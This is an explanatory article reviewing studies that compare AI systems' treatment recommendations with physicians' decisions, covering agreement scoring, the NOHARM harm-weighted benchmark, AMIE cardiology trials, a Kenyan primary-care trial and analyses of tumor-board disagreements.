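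The models named 494,328 interventions in these responses, or about 14 per response. They recommended 85.3 percent of them, advised against 8.8 percent, and mentioned most of the rest without taking a position. "Intervention" was a broad category that included helplines, support groups, books and blood tests. Only 40 percent of the interventions, or between five and six per response, matched the researchers' lists of specific drugs, therapies, procedures and digital tools.

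Flathers and colleagues deliberately gave the audit no answer key, because mental health experts often disagree about what is appropriate, so it can't show how many of the recommendations were right. Instead, they gave 29 of the models the same cases with lists of up to 139 options and asked them to rate each option as an initial treatment, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent).

The models mostly recommended options they rated well, but less so when the question was narrow. Among options that appeared in at least 5 percent of responses, 136 of 777 had an average rating below zero for the narrow questions, compared with eight of 239 for the open question. A model asked whether it would recommend any procedures can answer no, but it often names some that it would not have raised unprompted.

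The responses recommended most of the poorly rated options only in certain circumstances. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, 95 percent of responses to the question about procedures recommended deep brain stimulation, which requires implanting electrodes in the brain. The models rated it −1.8 as an initial treatment, but 382 of the 408 responses that mentioned it reserved it for illness that had not improved with other treatments. Of the 293 responses that mentioned the antipsychotic drugs aripiprazole or risperidone for this disorder, 291 suggested adding them to another treatment or using them after a treatment had only partly worked.

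An agreement score based only on treatment names would leave out those conditions and record brain surgery as a recommendation for someone who hadn't yet tried a drug. The audit's coding rules also counted conditional recommendations as recommendations, so the 85.3 percent includes many treatments that the models did not suggest trying now.

The treatments that the models listed also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, the models recommended it in 92 percent of responses to clinicians, 36 percent of responses to relatives and 18 percent of responses to people with the disorder. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it in 91, 83 and 79 percent of responses. The models evidently had information about the drug in every case, so a low recall score for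 the open question would have measured how they adapt to their reader more than the information they have.

Models that gave longer lists also tended to recommend more treatments that they later rated badly. Claude Opus 5 recommended an unusually broad range of treatments, and it later gave a score below zero to 14 percent of those it was asked to rate, the highest share of any model. Across the 29 models, the correlation between the number of recommendations per response and this kind of inconsistency was 0.38, so list length explained only part of it.

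### For and against long lists

The best argument for a long list is that it can remind doctors of something they forgot. A doctor who already knows nine of the ten items can skip them in a few seconds, and the tenth may be important. The Mainz tumor board changed one of its 17 plans in this way. The head and neck researchers also thought long lists could be useful for teaching and for helping patients make an informed decision, but they thought ChatGPT gave too little information about the prognosis under each treatment for that.

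*Assessing the role of advanced artificial intelligence as a tool* also makes an argument against offering several treatments at once. Members of a tumor board could presumably name all the same treatments, but they name only the one with the best prognosis or the best fit for the patient. Choosing is the hard part of the job, and a model that offers six treatments leaves it to the reader. The paper cites a similar conclusion by Benary and colleagues, who in 2023 compared four language models with a physician on ten invented patients with advanced cancer. The models named many options but scored below the physician on measures including precision, recall and F1. Benary and colleagues considered the models useful mainly for generating ideas.

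Long lists can also be expensive. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians*, published in November 2026, describes a study in which 24 AI systems received the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. At Medicare prices, the tests and referrals the systems recommended cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for those the treating physicians had ordered. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs. The physician had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and every system recommended some in those visits. Telling the systems to keep costs down only narrowed the gap.

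The study's lead author, Dvir Aran, said that the systems offer "suggestions, not plans of care". That seems fair, although the physicians had examined their patients and the systems had only the notes. Some physicians may also have ordered too little. Neither a price nor a count of options can show which of the extra tests would have helped a patient.

### How NOHARM rates each action

Someone has to judge each additional item on a list separately to find out whether it is useful, harmless or dangerous. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this for thousands of possible actions in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). The latest version, from July 2026, includes newer models and a randomized study of physicians.

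The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question about a patient to a specialist. The researchers chose 100 consultations from a database of 16,399, taking ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. They changed details that could have identified the patients, and in 61 percent of the cases they made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts. A case went into the final set only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommendations.

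To list everything a doctor might plausibly do for each patient, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions. This produced 17,278 options. The researchers then merged those that meant the same thing, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case, including tests, drugs, procedures, follow-up visits and advice to the patient.

Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. For most cases, at least two of them were specialists in the field. The rating reflects both whether the action would do the patient more good than harm and how much harm the wrong decision could cause.

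| Rating | Judgment | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should be done | Severe if left out | 24 |
| 8 | Should be done | Moderate if left out | 8 |
| 7 | Should be done | Mild if left out | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None assigned | 1/3 |
| 3 | Should not be done | Mild if done | 1 |
| 2 | Should not be done | Moderate if done | 8 |
| 1 | Should not be done | Severe if done | 24 |

Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Inappropriate ones include opioids for the pain and a trip to the emergency room. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe; if they disagreed, the researchers lowered its severity by one level.

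The raters could also mark two actions as equivalent, such as two antibiotics that would work equally well, so that a model gets credit for naming either one. This is the main advantage over the list measures above, which would penalize a model for choosing the antibiotic the specialist didn't mention.

### From ratings to a score

Each model gets a case and writes an assessment and plan in free text. Another language model picks out the actions in the answer and matches them to the rated list, and another checks the matches. Wu and colleagues compared this automatic grading with physicians' judgments of 1,410 actions. The weighted kappa between the grader and the physicians was 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.78 between physicians.

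Precision and recall then work as before, except that each action counts according to its weight. Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, rated 9, 8 and 7, with a total weight of 33. A model recommends the actions rated 9 and 7, misses the one rated 8 and adds a mildly harmful one rated 3. Its recall is 25/33 (76 percent), its precision is 25/26 (96 percent) and its F1 is 85 percent.

Another model makes the same harmful addition but recommends the actions rated 8 and 7 and misses the one rated 9. Without weights, both models would have a precision and recall of 67 percent. With weights, this model's recall is only 9/33, or 27 percent. Its final score for the case is zero because the researchers give no credit for any answer with a severe error.

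Longer answers had higher recall, so the scoring method reduces the recall of any answer longer than the longest reference answer based on the experts' recommendations. The limit is about 1,570 characters, or roughly 250 words. Without this penalty, a model could improve its score by listing as many treatments as possible.

The weights are the most arbitrary part of the method. Wu and colleagues chose the ratio of 1 to 8 to 24 because it produced a stable ranking of the models, not because anyone had measured that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. The choice seems to have little effect on the ranking, which closely follows the rate of severe errors alone, but it matters more when interpreting an F1 score by itself.

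The list of actions also limits what the test can detect. Eight language models produced the list, so it may lack a good option that none of them proposed. And because precision covers only recommendations that match a listed action, it would not count a dangerous suggestion that isn't on the list.

### Severe harm and omissions

In the latest version of the paper, the best model's answers could lead to severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases and the worst model's in 24.6 percent, though the abstract of one version gives the highest rate as 22.6 percent. Reassuring the patient and doing nothing else could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

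These figures describe potential harm as rated by the specialists, and nobody treated a patient according to the answers. The cases were puzzling enough for a primary care doctor to ask for help but rarely urgent, so the rates could be quite different in a hospital ward or at an ordinary appointment.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, in which a model left out something essential rather than recommending something dangerous. The share was even higher for the weaker models. The grading probably inflates the share somewhat, because an action that a model implied but didn't state can count as missing.

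Doing nothing counted as a severe error in 37 percent of cases. A plan with no actions can hardly include a dangerous one, so roughly 37 percent of cases had at least one action that all three raters considered critical. In the other 63 percent, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If omissions made up 80 percent of the worst model's severe errors, it missed a critical action in about 20 percent of all cases, or more than half of the cases that had one. The best model missed a critical action in at most 8 percent of the cases that had one.

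Most agreement studies would not detect this kind of error. Any-match counts a case as a success if the specialist's main treatment is on the model's list, even if the model omitted the blood test that makes the treatment safe. First-choice match also misses the omission. Recall can detect it, but only if the reference standard includes the blood test, and a tumor board's one-line decision usually doesn't.

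Omissions on this scale also strengthen the case for longer lists, but only in terms of harm to the patient. Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore cost, so a needless but harmless test would often get a rating of 4 to 6, and recommending it would barely lower a model's score. The extra tests that tripled the cost of the AI plans in the cost study might therefore have raised the same models' NOHARM scores, if some of those tests were important.

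Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by having a model revise its own answer or another model's, or combine several independent answers. This improved the results only when a strong model wrote the final version, evidently because a model combining lists must be able to tell which items to keep. The three best combinations all ended with GPT-5.5 and had a higher F1 and fewer severe errors than the best single model.

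### The study of 101 generalists

Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians from across the United States to compare the models with the doctors who normally send such questions. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including that chat window and commercial medical AI products. The researchers varied the order and graded the 606 plans in the same way as the models' answers.

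The physicians wrote plans with significantly higher F1 scores when they had access to AI, both with the chat alone and with free choice of resources (p < 0.001 for each). Because every physician worked under all three conditions, a difference in skill between groups can't explain the result. Some physicians may have learned from an AI answer and done better on a later case without AI, but that would have made the benefit of AI look smaller.

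Even with AI, the physicians scored well below the best models working alone, partly because many of them hardly used it. The chat was available in 404 of the 606 cases, but physicians sent it a message in only 220 of those (54 percent), although some used another AI tool instead. In at least half of those 220 cases, they sent just one message. Sending more made no difference to the score.

The physicians who used AI improved more than the comparison of the assigned groups suggests, but this is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more careful in general or had easier cases.

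The researchers also compared what GPT-5.4 had suggested in the chats with what the physicians finally wrote, looking for actions rated 7 or higher that only one of them had included. The physicians left out a substantial number of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, some of them essential. Wu and colleagues describe this as ignoring the advice, but such data don't show whether a physician considered a suggestion and rejected it or never read that far down the list.

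Advice to the patient, such as which symptoms should prompt a return visit, made up a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models', while diagnostic tests made up a larger share of the models' errors. Their errors were otherwise broadly similar.

Some of the missing advice may reflect how doctors write. Many would warn a patient about side effects in conversation but leave the warning out of a written plan, and the grader can credit only what is written. A model has no later conversation to rely on and tends to write everything down. The physicians received almost the same instructions as the models, which should reduce this difference, but doctors who have written short notes for decades may find it hard to change that habit in response to one prompt.

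The difference in diagnostic tests is more surprising, because in the cost study the AI systems ordered far more tests than physicians did. The two results are compatible if the models often order routine panels but miss the specific test a case requires. The shares are also percentages of each side's own errors, so diagnostic errors could make up a larger share of the models' errors even if the models made fewer of them.

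Wu and colleagues also took the best physician plan for each case and found that these plans matched the best single model. This suggests that others in the group had most of the knowledge that individual physicians lacked. But the researchers could pick the best plans only because they had already graded them all, and the best of several attempts will nearly always beat a typical one. A clinic with several plans for the same patient would still have to work out which one to follow, as would a reader with a list of six treatments.

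## Blinded comparisons and randomized trials

An agreement score can't show that a model recommended a better treatment than the specialist did. In a blinded comparison, other specialists rate both plans or choose between them, so they can judge the model's plan to be better. The MYCIN evaluation and the study of plans for rheumatic patients both used this method.

The raters' judgment replaces the specialist's decision as the standard. This helps if the raters know more about the disease than the people they are judging. But raters have their own habits and blind spots, and they can judge only the written information they are given.

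### What gives the author away

Removing the names from treatment plans is often not enough to hide who wrote them. In the rheumatology study, the length of GPT-4's plans probably made them recognizable. A model's plan may also have headings, bullet points and standard precautions, while a doctor's may contain typing errors or local abbreviations. Researchers can reduce these differences by giving both sides the same form or word limit. They can also have someone rewrite every plan in one style, though this could add or remove clinical details.

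A simple way to check blinding is to ask the raters who wrote each answer. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, where two physicians rated lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and models. Each list was limited to five diagnoses, which removed most of the difference in length. One physician answered "can't tell" 83.6 percent of the time and the other 94.4 percent, and the researchers call the blinding successful.

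That seems mostly right, but the first physician made a guess only 16.4 percent of the time and guessed correctly 15.2 percent of the time. If both figures are shares of all the lists, more than nine in ten of that physician's guesses were right, which suggests that a rater who usually can't tell may still recognize some answers.

Even perfect blinding doesn't stop raters from rewarding completeness. Raters comparing two plans side by side can easily see that only one mentions screening the patient's family, but they need more thought to notice that the same plan includes a scan the patient doesn't need.

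### AMIE and the general cardiologists

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental medical system from Google. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, compared an early version with three general cardiologists on 204 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. AMIE and the cardiologists read the same written test reports and filled in the same form on diagnosis, referral and management. Four subspecialists in these diseases then compared the answers without knowing their source.

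The subspecialists preferred AMIE's answer for 45 percent of patients and the cardiologist's for 40 percent, and called the rest a tie. On management alone, they preferred AMIE by 48 to 35 percent. Yet they found clinically significant errors in 42 of AMIE's answers (21 percent), nearly twice as many as in the cardiologists' (22, or 11 percent), a difference that preference scores alone would not have shown.

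The cardiologists and AMIE also made different kinds of errors. Omissions, such as a missed diagnosis or no screening for relatives, made up 92 percent of the cardiologists' errors. About 65 percent of AMIE's errors were suggestions of unnecessary care. Most of these were extra scans or heart monitoring, but 9 percent of its errors involved invasive tests or procedures. The error counts don't show which answers were safer, because a missed diagnosis could be fatal while an unnecessary heart monitor is mostly a nuisance.

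O'Sullivan and colleagues report that AMIE did better than the cardiologists in five of the ten areas they compared. They used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and is easier to pass. With the usual two-sided test, only three of the five differences would be statistically significant, and two of those, including the one for management, only narrowly.

Two months later, the cardiologists saw each case again, along with AMIE's answer and their own original answer, which they could revise. They changed 195 of the 204 answers. The subspecialists preferred the revised answer for 64 percent of patients and the original for 3 percent.

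Part of this apparently huge benefit may come from taking a second look at the case, because no cardiologist revised an answer without AMIE's help. The revised answers also started from the originals, so adding one useful sentence, for example about family screening, could alone make the new version better.

### The randomized cardiology trial

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used a stronger design. They took 107 consecutive cases from the same clinic and assigned each to two of nine general cardiologists at Stanford. One of the two, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions in a chat. Both cardiologists could see the original scans and the written reports, while AMIE had only the reports. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

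One of three subspecialists then compared each pair of answers, again without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. The table compares the trial with the earlier study.

| | 2024: AMIE alone | 2024: cardiologists alone | 2026: cardiologists with AMIE | 2026: cardiologists alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 45% | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| Preferred on management | 48% | 35% | 46% | 30% |
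| Clinically significant error | 21% | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| Important content missing | 17% | 22% | 18% | 37% |

The best evidence for AMIE is in the last two rows. With its help, the number of answers with a significant error fell from 26 to 14 (p = 0.033), and the number with important omissions fell from 40 to 19 (p = 0.002). Both p-values come from McNemar's test.

The preferences are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The subspecialists preferred the assisted answer in 50 cases and the unassisted answer in 35, with 22 ties. The researchers compared 47 percent with 33 percent as if the percentages came from separate groups of cases, and their p-value of 0.02 is consistent with a one-sided test. But both percentages come from the same set of choices, in which preferring one answer meant not preferring the other. If the subspecialists had no real preference, a split at least as uneven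 as 50 to 35 would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. For management, where the split was 49 to 32, the probability is about 8 percent.

The trial didn't test AMIE alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists corrected AMIE's mistakes. The 13 percent error rate for assisted cardiologists isn't comparable with AMIE's 21 percent in 2024, because the subspecialists may have judged more strictly in the later study. The error rate for unassisted cardiologists more than doubled between the two studies, even though the later group could see the scans.

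The subspecialists also worked at the clinic where the researchers had developed AMIE's instructions. The specialists who rated the answers were not the ones who worked on the instructions, but the two groups may have had similar ideas of a good answer. As with Watson for Oncology, a system that reflects one institution's preferences could perform worse elsewhere.

### What the cardiologists thought of it

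The cardiologists reported that AMIE helped their assessment in 57 percent of cases and saved time in about half. They knew when they were using it, so these reports are less reliable than the blinded ratings.

The cardiologists also disagreed with each other about how much AMIE helped. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* lists each cardiologist's answers separately. One reported that AMIE had helped in all 14 of their cases and had saved more than half their time in 13 of them. The other eight together reported savings that large in only 12 of 93 cases, and one of those eight reported that AMIE had caused a delay in seven of ten cases.

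The cardiologist who reported the delays also reported three of the seven clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements that AMIE had made up. Four others reported none in 45 cases. This could be chance, or some cardiologists may have checked more carefully than others. If they did, the overall rate of 6.5 percent is probably too low.

### Management scores and longer answers

Goh and colleagues (2025) tested management more directly in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources alone. The physicians answered questions about five written cases based on real patients, receiving new information as each case progressed. Graders scored the answers using a key that a group of experts had agreed on.

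Writing such a key is difficult because the right plan often depends on the patient's circumstances. Goh and colleagues give the example of a 2 cm lump that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, and a scheduled one for someone who will. A patient who wants to avoid a procedure could have a PET scan instead, and one with a short life expectancy might need only repeat imaging.

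Physicians with GPT-4 scored an average of 43 out of 100, compared with 36 for those without it. The estimated benefit was 6.5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 44, so adding a physician did not measurably improve its score.

The scoring key gave points for good answers, up to a limit for each question, but deducted none for bad ones, so physicians could list more steps without risking a lower score. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every additional 100 characters, and adjusting for response length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points.

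This adjustment may go too far, because including an extra correct step also makes an answer longer. The fairest estimate is probably between the two figures. Graders judged that about the same share of answers could cause severe harm with GPT-4 (7.7 percent) as without it (7.5 percent), so the higher scores didn't come with clearly safer plans.

Detail can help a model on other measures too, such as precision. A precise plan is easier to carry out than a vague one, but it can still name the wrong drug. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), AMIE's treatment recommendations at the first visit met the standard for precision 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for primary care physicians. At the next two visits, the figures were about 90 percent for AMIE and 70 percent for the physicians. The study included 21 physicians and 100 simulated scenarios with several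 visits each, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the five cases from the GPT-4 trial to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its median score was 89 percent. In the earlier trial, the median was 42 percent for GPT-4, 41 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 34 percent for physicians without it.

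The comparison of plans was not blinded. Two physicians scored the new answers, while the other scores came from the earlier trial, so a difference in grading may explain part of the gap. The physicians in that trial also had only about an hour for all five cases. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because at 0.3 points per 100 characters, an answer would need more than 15,000 extra characters to gain 47 points. The result is good evidence that o1-preview's answers covered much more of what the experts were looking for, though only on five cases.

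### The emergency cases

Brodeur and colleagues also tested a later version, o1, on 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two internal medicine specialists read the information available at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the lists blind. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

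| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The advantage over the better physician was largest when the least information was available, and it had shrunk to two of the 76 cases by the time patients were admitted.

The press release described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected that the task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make real-time decisions or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point in their paper, noting that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs care first, what to do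 immediately and whether to admit the patient.

A better list of diagnoses doesn't necessarily change treatment decisions. If a patient has a high fever and dangerously low blood pressure, doctors usually start fluids and antibiotics before they know the source of the infection, so two doctors who suspect different sources could still give the same treatment for the first hour. Doctors could also agree on the diagnosis but disagree about whether a frail patient should have surgery.

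The emergency comparison is therefore strong evidence about diagnosis but very weak evidence about treatment. It also doesn't break down the model's mistakes by type of patient, so, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out, nobody knows whether they were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who didn't speak English.

### General models and specialized tools

Comparisons between AI systems also depend on the test. Specialized clinical tools beat general models on NOHARM, but a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found the opposite on real questions from physicians.

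Both results could be right because the tasks differ. A physician's question may concern one drug or one test result, and a clear explanation can answer it well. NOHARM requires a complete plan and gives no credit for one with a severe error. A general model could therefore explain a drug better than a specialized tool and still get a lower NOHARM score.

Prompts can also affect the ranking. A specialized tool usually comes with its own instructions and medical sources, so giving two systems the same prompt doesn't make their inputs the same. Scoring one set of answers with both methods would show how much of the reversal comes from the scoring and how much from the questions.

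### A trial that measured care

Randomization made the comparisons between doctors with and without AI fairer. But the cardiology studies, the GPT-4 trial and the tests of o1 all measured written answers, and none of them changed a patient's treatment.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured patient care. The trial ran at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomized trials of generative AI to test patient outcomes.

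Clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, provided the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them an assistant based on GPT-4o and had the other 51 work as usual. The assistant read the officer's notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could follow or ignore.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high when officers had the assistant. But treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

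After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw figures, probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

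Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the assistant. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

### Why better plans may not help patients

About 98 percent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The written plans may also have improved more than the care patients received. Officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, and the trial found no clear difference in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly, though the confidence interval for that measure was wide.

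Officers often didn't follow good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Officers followed it fully in 20 percent, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts judged 72 percent of these decisions unjustified.

Following the advice more often would also carry some risk. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The model's advice fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, but 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. These counts don't show the net effect on patients, because the risks may have differed in severity and there was no control group.

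Medical AI that was not a language model reduced deaths in a randomized trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the trial of 15,965 hospital patients, in which the software's only job was to read heart tracings and warn doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group.

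That trial also had a statistical advantage, because death was much more common among its patients. In the Kenyan trial, only 31 of more than 9,000 patients died or went into hospital. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of treatment advice for seriously ill hospital patients could be much smaller.

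## What the disagreements turned out to be

A model and a specialist can disagree for at least five reasons, and an agreement score counts every disagreement against the model. In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has had surgery for colon cancer that had spread to nearby lymph nodes. The tumor board recommends capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet. A model reads a summary of her case and recommends capecitabine plus oxaliplatin, an infusion that can cause lasting numbness in the hands and feet.

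| Explanation | What might have happened | What a study must record |
|---|---|---|
| The model erred | The summary mentioned nerve damage from diabetes, which oxaliplatin can worsen, and the model ignored it | The exact text the model received and its full answer |
| The board erred | The board overlooked a laboratory report of cancer in six lymph nodes, a risk high enough to justify both drugs | What the board had in front of it, and a blinded review by outside specialists |
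| Both choices were acceptable | At her age the second drug adds a small, uncertain benefit, and good specialists differ about it | Whether several outside specialists would accept each plan |
| The model lacked a fact | She had told her surgeon that she sews for a living and wouldn't risk numb fingers | The board's reasons, written down at the meeting |
| The two followed different rules | The hospital's own protocol reserves oxaliplatin for patients under 70 | Each side's guideline and its version, local protocols and the treatments available |

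More than one of these can be true of the same patient. For example, the board might have overlooked the laboratory report but known about the sewing.

Researchers can test for a missing fact by asking the model again, several times with the fact in the summary and several times without it. If the model drops oxaliplatin only when the summary mentions the sewing, the missing fact probably explains the disagreement. The same test works for the hospital's protocol. It can't show that the board erred, which requires a reviewer who doesn't assume that the board was right.

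### Twelve disagreements in Hamburg

The Hamburg researchers behind *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* went back to all 12 of their disagreements. They traced three to faulty referral forms and one to GPT-4 overlooking a warning about a poor scan. In three more, they think GPT-4 failed to grasp how complicated the case was:

- One patient's tumor looked removable on the scan, but a very high blood marker suggested that the cancer might have spread. The board wanted surgeons to look inside the abdomen first, while GPT-4 recommended drug treatment before surgery.
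- Another patient's cancer had broken through the wall of a lymph node. The board wanted treatment before surgery, and GPT-4 wanted to operate immediately.
- The last was malnourished and had a narrowing of the digestive tract that doctors couldn't treat through an endoscope. The board chose immediate surgery, but GPT-4 recommended treatment first because the tumor was only borderline removable.

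These look like errors of judgment. A general preference for or against surgery can't explain them, since GPT-4 recommended surgery too readily for one patient and not readily enough for another. The malnourished patient's case may not be an error of judgment, because the forms rarely recorded weight loss and GPT-4 may not have been told how badly nourished this patient was.

The researchers found no evident cause for the other five disagreements. In three of them, the board chose surgery and GPT-4 recommended more tests. In some of the five, either choice may have been acceptable, or the board may have been wrong. The study could not detect this because the board was the reference standard, and every cause on the researchers' list is a fault in the model or in the information it received.

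The paper also calls the causes "presumed", which is fair because the researchers recorded GPT-4's first answer and didn't ask again with the three faulty forms corrected. They compared the number of empty fields on the forms for patients with and without a disagreement, and found no significant difference. But two of the three faulty forms had a wrong or outdated entry, which a count of empty fields would not detect.

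### Frailty and local resources in Bosnia

The best-known example of disagreements with causes outside the prompt is a study of 91 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment*, Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025) asked four oncologists, two of them members of the tumor board, to compare ChatGPT-4.0's recommendations with the board's and rate how far they agreed with ChatGPT's. The average rating was 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 4. The oncologists agreed with each other only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31. Umihanic and colleagues call this moderate, but on the usual scale "moderate" starts at 0.41.

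According to *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, the disagreements often arose because the prompt didn't mention a patient's frailty or the limits of local resources. This is the review's interpretation, since the study didn't record why the two sides disagreed. Umihanic and colleagues say their prompts left out patients' preferences and social circumstances. For frailty and resources, they cite earlier studies of Watson for Oncology. One linked disagreements over stomach cancer to age over 80, poor general fitness and differences between local guidelines. In another, from China, Watson matched doctors' choice of chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer in only 27.5 percent of cases, partly because it recommended drugs that weren't available there.

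Both explanations are still plausible for Tuzla. The paper's sample prompt gives a woman's age and the details of her tumor, and notes that she has no other illnesses. It omits her general fitness and which treatments the hospital can provide, so ChatGPT couldn't have taken either into account.

Judging from the published percentages, the oncologists disagreed with ChatGPT in 48 of their 364 ratings (13 percent), including nine of the 20 ratings for the five patients whose need for hormone-blocking treatment was undecided. The model may not be at fault in those nine, because it is hard to match a decision that the board hasn't fully made.

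Of the 48 ratings that disagreed with ChatGPT, 40 were for the 31 women whose records didn't show whether they had ever given birth. The rate of disagreement was 32 percent for these women and 3 percent for everyone else, a much larger difference than for any feature of the tumor. Childbirth rarely decides how doctors treat breast cancer, so something else probably explains the difference. These women's files may have lacked other details too, which would make missing information the main cause of disagreement in this study. The women may also have been older or sicker than the others. The paper doesn't comment on the pattern, and researchers would have to go back to the files to explain it.

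### When reviewers preferred the AI

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) went much further in checking whether the doctors had been wrong. It examined 461 video visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group in Los Angeles with a company called K Health. The patients had common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections. K Health's system questioned them by chat, read their medical records and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The system combines several smaller prediction models with rules based on guidelines and isn't a language model, so the study is more useful as an example of how to investigate disagreements than as evidence of what a chatbot would recommend.

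A visit counted as agreement only if the AI and the physician matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the tests and the referrals. This happened in 57 percent of visits. For all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 of the 262 agreements, reviewers then rated both the AI's and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful.

| | AI | Physicians |
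|---|---|---|
| Rated optimal | 77% | 67% |
| Rated potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other side | 21% | 11% |

In the remaining 68 percent of visits, the AI and the physician got the same rating. If all the differences in ratings came from the 199 disagreements, the AI was rated higher in about 48 percent of those, the physician in 26 percent, and the two were rated equally in the other 26 percent.

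The reviewers also gave reasons for 111 disagreements in which at least one side's decision was inadequate or harmful. About 61 percent resulted from a physician's mistake, such as prescribing antibiotics for a virus or failing to order a urine culture for someone with repeated infections. About 20 percent resulted from a mistake by the AI, most often sending a patient to the emergency room unnecessarily. In another 11 percent, the AI lacked information that the physician had. Some patients told the physician something different from what they had typed in the chat, and some had a condition that the physician could see on video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

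The results are probably biased somewhat in the AI's favor. The reviewers knew whether each recommendation came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the review, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and interpreted the results. The reviewers' definition of "optimal" required following guidelines, which favors a system with guidelines built into its rules. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to give full recommendations.

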